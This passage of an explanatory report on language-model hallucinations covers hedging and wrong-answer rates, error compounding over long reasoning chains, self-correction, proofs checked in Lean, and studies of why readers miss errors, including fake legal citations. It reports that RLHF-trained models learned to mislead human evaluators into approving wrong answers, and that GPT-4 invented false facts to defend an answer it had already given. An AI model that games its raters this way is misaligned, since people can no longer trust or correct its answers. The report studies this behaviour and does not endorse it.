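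The models also ran at their lowest reasoning level or with reasoning turned off, and without web search. They might do better in ordinary use.

### How rarely a wrong answer carries a warning

The most useful results from Sadi and colleagues concern how answers were worded, and they depend less on where the questions came from. The raters marked an answer as hedged if it contained phrases such as "I think" or "might". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Some of these unhedged answers contained weaker qualifications such as "likely" or "generally", which the raters counted separately.

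Hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), so a hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong. But 40% of unhedged answers were also wrong, compared with 64% of hedged ones. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would still accept about three-quarters of the wrong answers and would lose about one in nine of the right ones.

The researchers used a measure called AUROC to summarise how well hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance of correctly guessing from the wording which is which, given one wrong and one right answer picked at random, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Hedging gave 0.56.

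The models hardly changed the wording of their answers when a question was missing information. When a question lacked its subject, they asked for clarification or declined 34% of the time. Otherwise they answered, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They mentioned that something was missing or stated what they had assumed in only 6% of their answers to incomplete questions.

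These figures use corrected scores. Both raters had made the same mistake of marking many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so their high agreement did not reveal it. The researchers changed 247 labels after an audit in which an AI assistant helped find the doubtful cases.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

These tests share the phrase "hallucination rate" or something close to it, but they count different things.

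| Test | Counted as an error | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | A wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly |
| PhantomBench | Any reply that is not an abstention | All questions about invented things |
| Microbe names | Any claim to know the species | All invented names |
| Sadi and colleagues | An answer that does not match the key | Questions the model tried to answer |

Averaging 59%, 42%, 34% and 57.4% would therefore be meaningless. Even for one model, rates can differ greatly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same afternoon. The model's rate on AA-Omniscience was about 50%. Readers cannot tell from these numbers whether the model is reliable unless they know what each test asked and what it counted.

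Across the tests, a model's tendency to guess is partly separate from how much knowledge it has. Fable 5.2 has far more knowledge than Gemini 4 Argon and guesses far more often when it lacks the answer. The tests also suggest that a question's wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 3.6 Flash was about seven times as likely to accept an invented term when asked what the term meant as when asked whether it existed. Someone who half remembers the name of an options strategy would do better to ask first whether the strategy exists.

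None of the four tests would have caught the error about the jade lizard. Their questions require single facts or short explanations, and the constructed answer defined the strategy correctly but was wrong about what followed from the definition.

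## Do errors build up over a long chain of reasoning?

Many specialised questions take more than one fact to answer. Working out someone's tax might take twenty steps, most of which use earlier results. If each of n steps is right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 20 steps all right | 50 steps all right | Length completed half the time |
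|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | about 693 steps |

The last column is ln(0.5)/ln(p), the number of steps at which the chance of making no errors falls to 50%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes this chain about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks.

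Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same mathematics. He argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that every token has some chance of taking an answer outside the set of reasonable ones, so the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. He added that this treats errors as independent, which he called "a very strong assumption". He was still describing autoregressive language models as "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) also predicts an exponential decline, even for tasks that follow a single path with no alternatives to search.

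If each token had a 1% chance of being a fatal error, a 500-word answer would be entirely right about once in 800 attempts. Assistants do far better, so either the rate is much lower or the formula does not describe them.

### What the formula assumes

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. The formula also assumes that every error matters.

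Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some questions are much harder for a model than others. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its questions and 98% of steps right on the rest. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, so the formula predicts that it will complete 500 steps without a mistake only 0.7% of the time. It will actually do so about 50% of the time, because it always succeeds on the easy half. This doesn't help a user with a hard question, because the model's chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake on that half is close to zero.

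Many errors are also harmless. A clumsy synonym does not change a conclusion, but a missing "not" can reverse it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore give a few key tokens a different error rate from the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, a is their error rate, and b is the much lower error rate of the other tokens. If a 500-word answer has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and errors elsewhere are negligible, the answer is right 82% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow more slowly than the length of the text. They have not measured k, a and b together on any one test, so their formula is a plausible but not established alternative to the simple one.

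Whether errors build up depends most on whether the model can recover from them. Miranda suggests treating reasoning as either on track or off track, with some chance of recovering at each step. If a system goes wrong at 1% of steps and has a 20% chance of recovering at each later step, its chance of being on track levels off at about 95%, however long the chain becomes. These rates are invented, and Miranda proposes a test without reporting results. To recover, a model must also correct everything that depended on the mistake. The models that scored Spanish stocks sometimes corrected a figure but left the old conclusion in place.

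These points all make the formula too pessimistic, but its assumption of a constant error rate can make it too optimistic, because an early mistake may make later ones more likely.

### How one mistake leads to another

The best-known demonstration uses models that are now obsolete. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each question asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities.

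GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745. That product is 9685, and when the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Over all three sets, GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%. When asked separately about the false claims in their explanations, GPT-4 rejected 87% and ChatGPT 67%, so most of these claims did not come from a lack of knowledge.

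Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the models answering before working through the problem. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. A single token does not allow enough computation to test whether a large number is prime, so the first word was often wrong. After "No", the natural continuation was a reason why the number was not prime, which had to be false because the number was prime.

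Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt removed the errors about senators and cut the error rates to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Current reasoning models work through a problem by default before answering, so they should be much less prone to this form of the mistake. But a false step within the reasoning can have the same effect. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly with the new prompt, its explanation contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

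Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether errors snowball in longer factual answers from small open models. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported too. The ratio rose with model size. In the smallest model, 74% of claims were unsupported after a supported claim and about 80% after an unsupported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, both rates were lower, at 29% and about 50%. Its ratio is higher mainly because it made fewer errors to begin with, so these figures don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable.

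Two false claims in a row may occur because the model is unreliable on that part of the subject. Chakrabarti therefore intervened while the models were writing, using a stronger model to steer them away from tokens where the two models' predictions differed unusually strongly. This removed 35% to 74% of the later unsupported claims. Intervening only between two false claims prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. The results suggest that the first error helps cause the next, though some of the improvement may come from information supplied by the stronger model.

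### Long tasks made of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues designed a task with trivial steps to measure how errors build up when a model has all the knowledge it needs. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of the small open models in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach a 50% chance of having made a mistake. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

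The researchers then tested whether the models' earlier mistakes were causing later ones. They rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors, so length alone did not hurt their accuracy. Their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. The model has learned to continue text in keeping with what came before, so wrong sums in the history make further wrong sums more likely.

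Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training with rewards for right answers may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removed old reasoning traces from the history, so the model worked out each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns helped models that did not reason, but prompting them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

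In a further test, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and measured how many each could add up while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering without any written steps, managed at most six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the simple formula held, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025. Adding numbers is also easier than most reasoning because the order doesn't matter.

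Newer models still struggle with long tasks when the steps are less simple. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which each mechanical event must lead to the next. In the coding tool Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored only about a fifth as much on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, perhaps because it could test and revise its code there. Longer scenes may also be harder in other ways, so compounding errors may not explain the whole decline.

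How a task is set up can matter as much as the model. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models lost track of the round number in an earlier experiment but kept track of it in the paper's own experiment, where they wrote the number down each round.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system called a language model separately for each move and gave it only the information needed for that move. It sampled answers until one led every other by a fixed margin of k votes, and discarded replies with warning signs such as a faulty format. It completed the puzzle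 without a mistake, using fairly small models that did not reason before answering.

If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%.

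So a model with a substantial error rate can still be part of a very reliable system. But the puzzle has a known procedure that divides into tiny steps, and few questions in law or medicine have one. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one, so if a model has learned a popular misconception, voting will select it.

### Can a model find and repair its own mistakes?

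In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four small open models. On school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models openly corrected the mistake in less than 6% of cases. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, their reasoning ended with a wrong answer but the final answer they gave was right. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected the mistake in 43% of cases on the same problems and 82% on a harder set.

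The models seldom recovered from their own mistakes. Without any inserted errors, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its trace on 17.5% of the school problems, and gave the right final answer in only about one in nine of those cases. The other models did no better. Inserted errors are easier to overcome because they often appear in problems the model could have solved, whereas its own errors tend to occur where it is weak. The comparison slightly understates how often the models recover, because it leaves out errors they made and corrected within the trace.

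A user can also ask a model to review its answer. The review may make right answers wrong as well as correct wrong ones, so *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends that evaluations record both. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recorded both for five models, which had no outside feedback. The table shows results for two model families on three kinds of task, as shares of all questions. In SAT problems, the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which can be hard to find but are easy to check. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many fields. The last two rows for each family cover multiple-choice questions.

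| Model and task | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

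On SAT problems, review removed about two thirds of the errors on average across the five models and made almost no right answers wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, review raised Haiku's accuracy slightly, but Haiku changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, which looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. Among BBEH tasks, models gained more from review where answers were easier to check, although other language models rated how easy the checking was.

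Knowing where the error is also helps. *AhaPro* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable but improves when someone tells the model where it went wrong. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models looked for the first wrong step in their own failed attempts and restarted from just before it. They reached the right answer nearly twice as often when the steps they kept were all correct as when those steps included an error. The researchers identified the failed attempts with an answer key, which someone asking a real question does not have.

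### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that long chains of reasoning need not fail. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof that a fluid that starts out smooth and at rest can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations of its motion break down. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program checks each Lean proof and rejects it if any step does not follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check this version, and that anyone can now repeat the check.

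There were other successes. In May, Scott Aaronson described in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* how a DeepMind team had settled nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using an AI system that also wrote its proofs in Lean. In the summer, OpenAI released ten further results with Lean versions. Lean would have rejected any of these proofs if it had contained a single invalid inference.

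The proofs don't show that the models rarely make mistakes. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Simon Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many. A model working with Lean can also make many mistakes and still finish a proof, because the checker rejects each faulty step and the model can try again. The proofs therefore refute the assumption that errors are permanent, at least for a model with a reliable checker. They provide little evidence about the accuracy of a long answer that nothing has checked.

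Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a person can check this for OpenAI's ten results by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. A proof that Lean accepts can also rest on false assumptions. The Lean project *P vs NP* concerns whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One of its earlier approaches relied on assumptions that the project later proved false in Lean. Any statement can be derived from assumptions that are provably false, so valid steps from them could not settle the question.

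Few specialised fields have anything comparable. Programmers can run tests, but a program may pass them all and still fail on an untested input. In finance, a few lines of code can check the payoff of a jade lizard at every price, but they can't check whether the trader has overlooked a dividend. A database can confirm that a court case exists, but deciding whether it supports an argument takes legal judgement. In medicine, a calculator can check a dose for a given weight, but the choice of drug depends on a diagnosis that no program can prove.

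### When a premise is invented

In these fields, the weakest part of a chain is often a fact rather than an inference. Suppose a tenant receives a ruling on 3 March and asks an assistant how long she has to appeal. The assistant invents a limit of 60 days, counts forward correctly and tells her that the deadline is 2 May. If the real limit is 30 days, her time runs out on 2 April. The counting is right, and checking it again will not reveal the problem. (The case and both limits are made up.)

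If an answer needs m facts, each right with probability q, and n steps of reasoning, each right with probability p, the answer is right with probability qᵐ × pⁿ. With three obscure facts at 80% each and 20 steps at 99.9% each, the answer is right 50% of the time. Perfect reasoning would raise that only to 51%, while raising the accuracy of the facts to 95% would raise it to 84%. A model that reasons better may therefore still do poorly on specialised questions, unless its reasoning also leads it to look up the facts or notice that they conflict.

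Errors also carry forward in long tasks with many intermediate results. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) studied models analysing data over many turns. Errors specific to long tasks ranged from 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The most common were "cascade errors", where a model carried out the current step correctly but started from a wrong result. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early mistake, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, can produce work that is internally consistent but wrong. Models often respond to the resulting problems with local fixes instead of going back to the original assumption.

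A wrong answer can also lead a model to invent facts, as when GPT-4 made up factors of 9677 to support an answer it had already given. A false fact in a long answer may therefore be either the cause or the result of a wrong conclusion. If it is the result, asking about the fact in a separate chat may be enough to show that it is false.

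## Why do readers miss errors in multi-step answers?

The trader who asked about the jade lizard could have found the mistake in the constructed answer with a short calculation. She might never have tried, because the answer used the right terms and reached its advice in orderly steps. Experiments partly support the idea that people find a chain of reasoning harder to check than a fact, but they also show people accepting false facts that they could have looked up.

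### Why a step might be harder to check

Checking a step in an argument takes more work than checking a fact. A reader needs only a court case's name to find out whether it exists, but to check a step she has to know what it starts from, work out what follows, and compare her result with the one in the answer. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* that finding a subtle mistake often means reading several sentences closely and rebuilding the argument in one's head.

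A flawed step can also look sound until someone works out its consequences. Suppose an answer states that a fund gained 20% last year and lost 20% this year, so its investors are back where they started. Many readers would accept this, but $100 would grow to $120 and then shrink to $96. The mistake becomes obvious only when a reader tries a number, and she has little reason to do so if the answer immediately moves on.

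Missing conditions are a different problem because every sentence before the conclusion may be true. The constructed answer omits the condition that the credit must be at least as large as the width of the call spread. Readers may overlook the omission even if they know the rule, and if they don't, the answer gives them nothing about it to look up.

Finally, readers without expertise may judge an answer by what they can assess, such as its tone, layout and whether the terms sound right. However, a language model's style is weak evidence of its accuracy.

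### Which errors people notice

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people notice different kinds of error. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour shown was morally acceptable, and the step-by-step reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out an important step, introduced a contradiction, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text.

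Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows the share of participants who missed the error and rated their agreement or trust 5 or higher.

| Reasoning | Flagged an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed it and relied on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
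| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

People flagged about 16% of the sound reasoning chains, so some of their flags on flawed chains were probably false alarms too. They flagged chains with a missing step only 24 percentage points more often than sound ones, compared with more than 50 points for chains with a contradiction or an invented detail.

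The wording of the question may exaggerate the difference, because someone who noticed a gap might not have called it a factual or logical error. Park and colleagues also suggest that some participants thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating. That assumption is often sensible, since people regularly leave out obvious steps in conversation, but it fails when the missing step is a condition that does not hold, as with the jade lizard.

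The task also differs from checking a specialised answer. Moral judgements often have no agreed right answer, and participants could check an invented detail against the picture in front of them. A reader of tax advice has no such picture, so she might find invented details much harder to notice.

Language models had similar trouble with omissions when they checked the same kind of reasoning. With a general prompt, they caught 31% of the omissions. A prompt that described the types of error raised this to 79% without changing the false alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised it to 90%, but the models then also flagged half of the sound chains. Knowing what to look for might also help people, but the researchers did not test this. They found that omissions were the most common error in unaltered explanations from six models.

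### When readers know the subject

Lack of knowledge cannot explain every missed error. Zhou and colleagues had 125 undergraduates check four- to seven-step solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Each student judged ten solutions, nine with a planted error, and pointed out the wrong step in any they rejected.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to see the reasoning in one of four layouts: ordinary text, steps shown one at a time with the quantities in colour, lines of simple program code, or a diagram.

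| Layout | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Coloured steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

A student who rejected every solution would have judged 90% of them correctly, so the first column partly measures how willing students were to reject solutions. The second column is more informative, because randomly guessing which step was wrong would succeed at most a quarter of the time. The differences in time were small enough to be due to chance.

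These students knew how to do the arithmetic, yet they missed about a third of the wrong steps when the reasoning was shown as ordinary text. The reasoning was the same in every layout, so much of the difficulty must have come from following it on the page. The interactive layouts also included a summary of the problem, which may account for some of the improvement. The study shows that presentation affects how well people check steps, but it did not include isolated facts, so we can't conclude from it that steps are harder to check than facts.

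Engineering students did much better in a smaller study. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students GPT-5.1's answers to four multiple-choice questions on mechanics, electricity and magnetism. Two of the answers were wrong; 95% of the students rejected one and 89% rejected the other. Overall, the students were, if anything, too suspicious, accepting 7.9% of the wrong answers and rejecting 21.1% of the right ones.

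Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students do not reliably detect such errors. Their figures are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests, but the conditions were favourable. All the students had taken or were taking a relevant course, they knew they were looking for mistakes, and each solution gave only a brief reason for its answer. A student could solve the problem independently and compare the results without following GPT-5.1's reasoning. Few people can check a long answer about an unfamiliar area of law this way.

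### When readers are still learning

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people with less knowledge to draw on. They built a chatbot to help teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make certain factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook and search the web. Each reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it.

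On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), a release from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the practice scores suggest that many believed what they read.

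Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for an expert, but a beginner may know too little to notice a conflict, or may have learned something false. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less were more likely to report its errors correctly, and those who knew less about statistics had larger drops in their practice scores.

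It is unclear whether experience with AI helps readers catch errors. Li and colleagues found that people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors. Among Deutsch and Oca's engineering students, frequent users of AI did worse at judging the solutions. The second result comes from only 38 people and four questions, so it may not hold more widely.

The statistics chatbot made factual errors that learners could have checked, so being able to check an answer is not enough if the reader sees no reason to do so.

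### When checking makes people more confident

Even people who check can end up more certain of a wrong answer. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability of each, saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

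Participants had more confidence in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, even where those answers were wrong. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answers, but these did not improve their accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues think participants became more confident in an answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. Long answers give readers many chances to make this mistake. In the constructed jade lizard answer, a reader could confirm the name, the break-even price and the cash needed without testing the claim about a rally.

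Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Web pages may also have been confusing or misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. If so, careful researchers without AI could have gone wrong too. Participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not simply accepting its answers.

A comparison group of ten people answered the questions by searching the web without AI. Their average accuracy was also 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that starting without AI is better.

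An earlier experiment by the same researchers gives some further support for the bias. In it, 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5, an even older model. The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers moved less towards the answer it preferred than the other half did. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, though their overall accuracy was not significantly better. This suggests that seeing only one side of a question contributes to the problem.

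### How tone affects readers

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in others. Participants flagged errors in 50% of the hedged versions, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. These rates appear to include versions with sound reasoning, so part of the drop could reflect fewer false alarms. But tone had the largest effect when a step was missing, which readers already noticed least, so confident wording may do the most harm there.

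Confident wording hardly changed how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Asking people whether they trust an answer may therefore not show that its tone has made them less critical.

The experiment also showed a link between agreement and missed errors. People who missed an error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 on average, nearly as high as the 4.21 for sound reasoning. Those who noticed it averaged 3.30. Agreement may make people less careful, but noticing an error could also lower their agreement, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

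Deutsch and Oca cite a study by Kabir and colleagues of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. More than half of the answers contained errors, and participants overlooked them nearly 40% of the time. Participants often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct ones written by people because ChatGPT's were clear and professional in tone. *Plausibility as Failure* reports that evaluators relied more on surface features like these when tasks were denser. However, the researchers changed the rating forms along with the tasks, so density may not have been the cause.

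Training that rewards models for human approval can make their wrong answers more persuasive. Wen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people are likely to rate highly. People approved of the models' answers more often after this training, but the answers were not necessarily more correct.

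People also became worse at judging them. Evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance, on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on a programming task. When the researchers trained the model on a more accurate reward, it misled people far less often. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, so its figures do not describe current assistants, but the same incentive exists wherever developers reward answers for convincing a rater who cannot check them.

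### Fake citations in court

People miss errors even when they are easy to check, which suggests that the difficulty of reconstructing steps isn't the main reason. A lawyer can check whether a case exists by typing its citation into a free database. Yet in 2023 a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and many others have made the same mistake since.

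Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK.

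Charlotin mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so he leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that the court did not mention. His count also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he does not think there are many cases.

The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, with more than five weeks to go. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

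Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project (Hicks, 2026). Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. In April 2026, a court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. These lawyers, judges and arbitrators had the expertise to find and read a judgment.

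In many of the court cases, the person who filed the document probably never looked up the citation, so the cases do not show that lawyers find citations hard to check. The learners in the statistics experiment also often did not consult the sources available to them. Both examples show that an error can go unnoticed because nobody checks for it, even when checking would be easy.

The database may also undercount errors in legal reasoning, which a citation lookup cannot catch. Hicks points out that only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute can notice when a brief concedes a point it should have defended. She adds that in recent tests, even the strongest models sometimes conceded such points, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

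A copy of Charlotin's database from May 2026 fits this pattern. Of its 50 newest entries, 42 list invented material, such as a case that doesn't exist. Fifteen list a misrepresented case, and only two of those list no invented material. Perhaps models seldom misrepresent a case without also inventing one. Or judges may read a filing closely only after finding a fake citation, in which case many misrepresentations would go unnoticed in filings where every case is real.

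### Are chains really harder to check than facts?

None of these experiments compares isolated facts with steps in an argument while keeping the subject, difficulty and readers the same. Park and colleagues' study comes closest. In it, people noticed contradictions about as often as invented details, but omissions were much harder to notice. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that people overlook omissions than the broader claim that they find reasoning harder to check than facts.

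Written steps can also make an answer easier to check. If the assistant had replied only "open ten positions", the trader would have had to solve the whole problem herself. The longer answer includes the claim that the position has no upside risk, which she can test by calculating the profit at $110. The results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that such steps are more useful when the layout clearly shows where each number comes from.

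However, readers can draw the wrong conclusions from the steps. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 people with university degrees on reasoning traces for school mathematics problems. For each question, participants saw a sentence from a trace and picked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. The researchers had determined the right answer by removing the earlier sentences one at a time and having the model rewrite the later one. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

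In one problem, about a man running 60-metre sprints, the model wrote that each sprint was 60 metres. Removing an earlier sentence that gave this distance did not change what it wrote, but removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. A trace can therefore be a poor guide to what influenced the output, even when its argument is easy to follow. A reader can still check the argument, since its steps are valid or invalid whatever produced them.

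How hard an error is to find depends more on whether the reader has a quick, independent way to test it than on whether the error is in a fact or a step. The trader can test the claim about a rally with one subtraction, but she has no quick test for the dividend risk, even though it depends partly on facts she could look up.

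## Can a model tell when it is guessing, and does the answer show it?

A warning in the answer itself would help a reader who can't quickly check it. To give one reliably, a model needs an internal sign that it lacks the facts, and that sign has to affect what it writes. Researchers have found such signs in several models, but the answers often show little trace of them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

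A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied these numbers with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them down into many components called features, each active on only a small share of text. They asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

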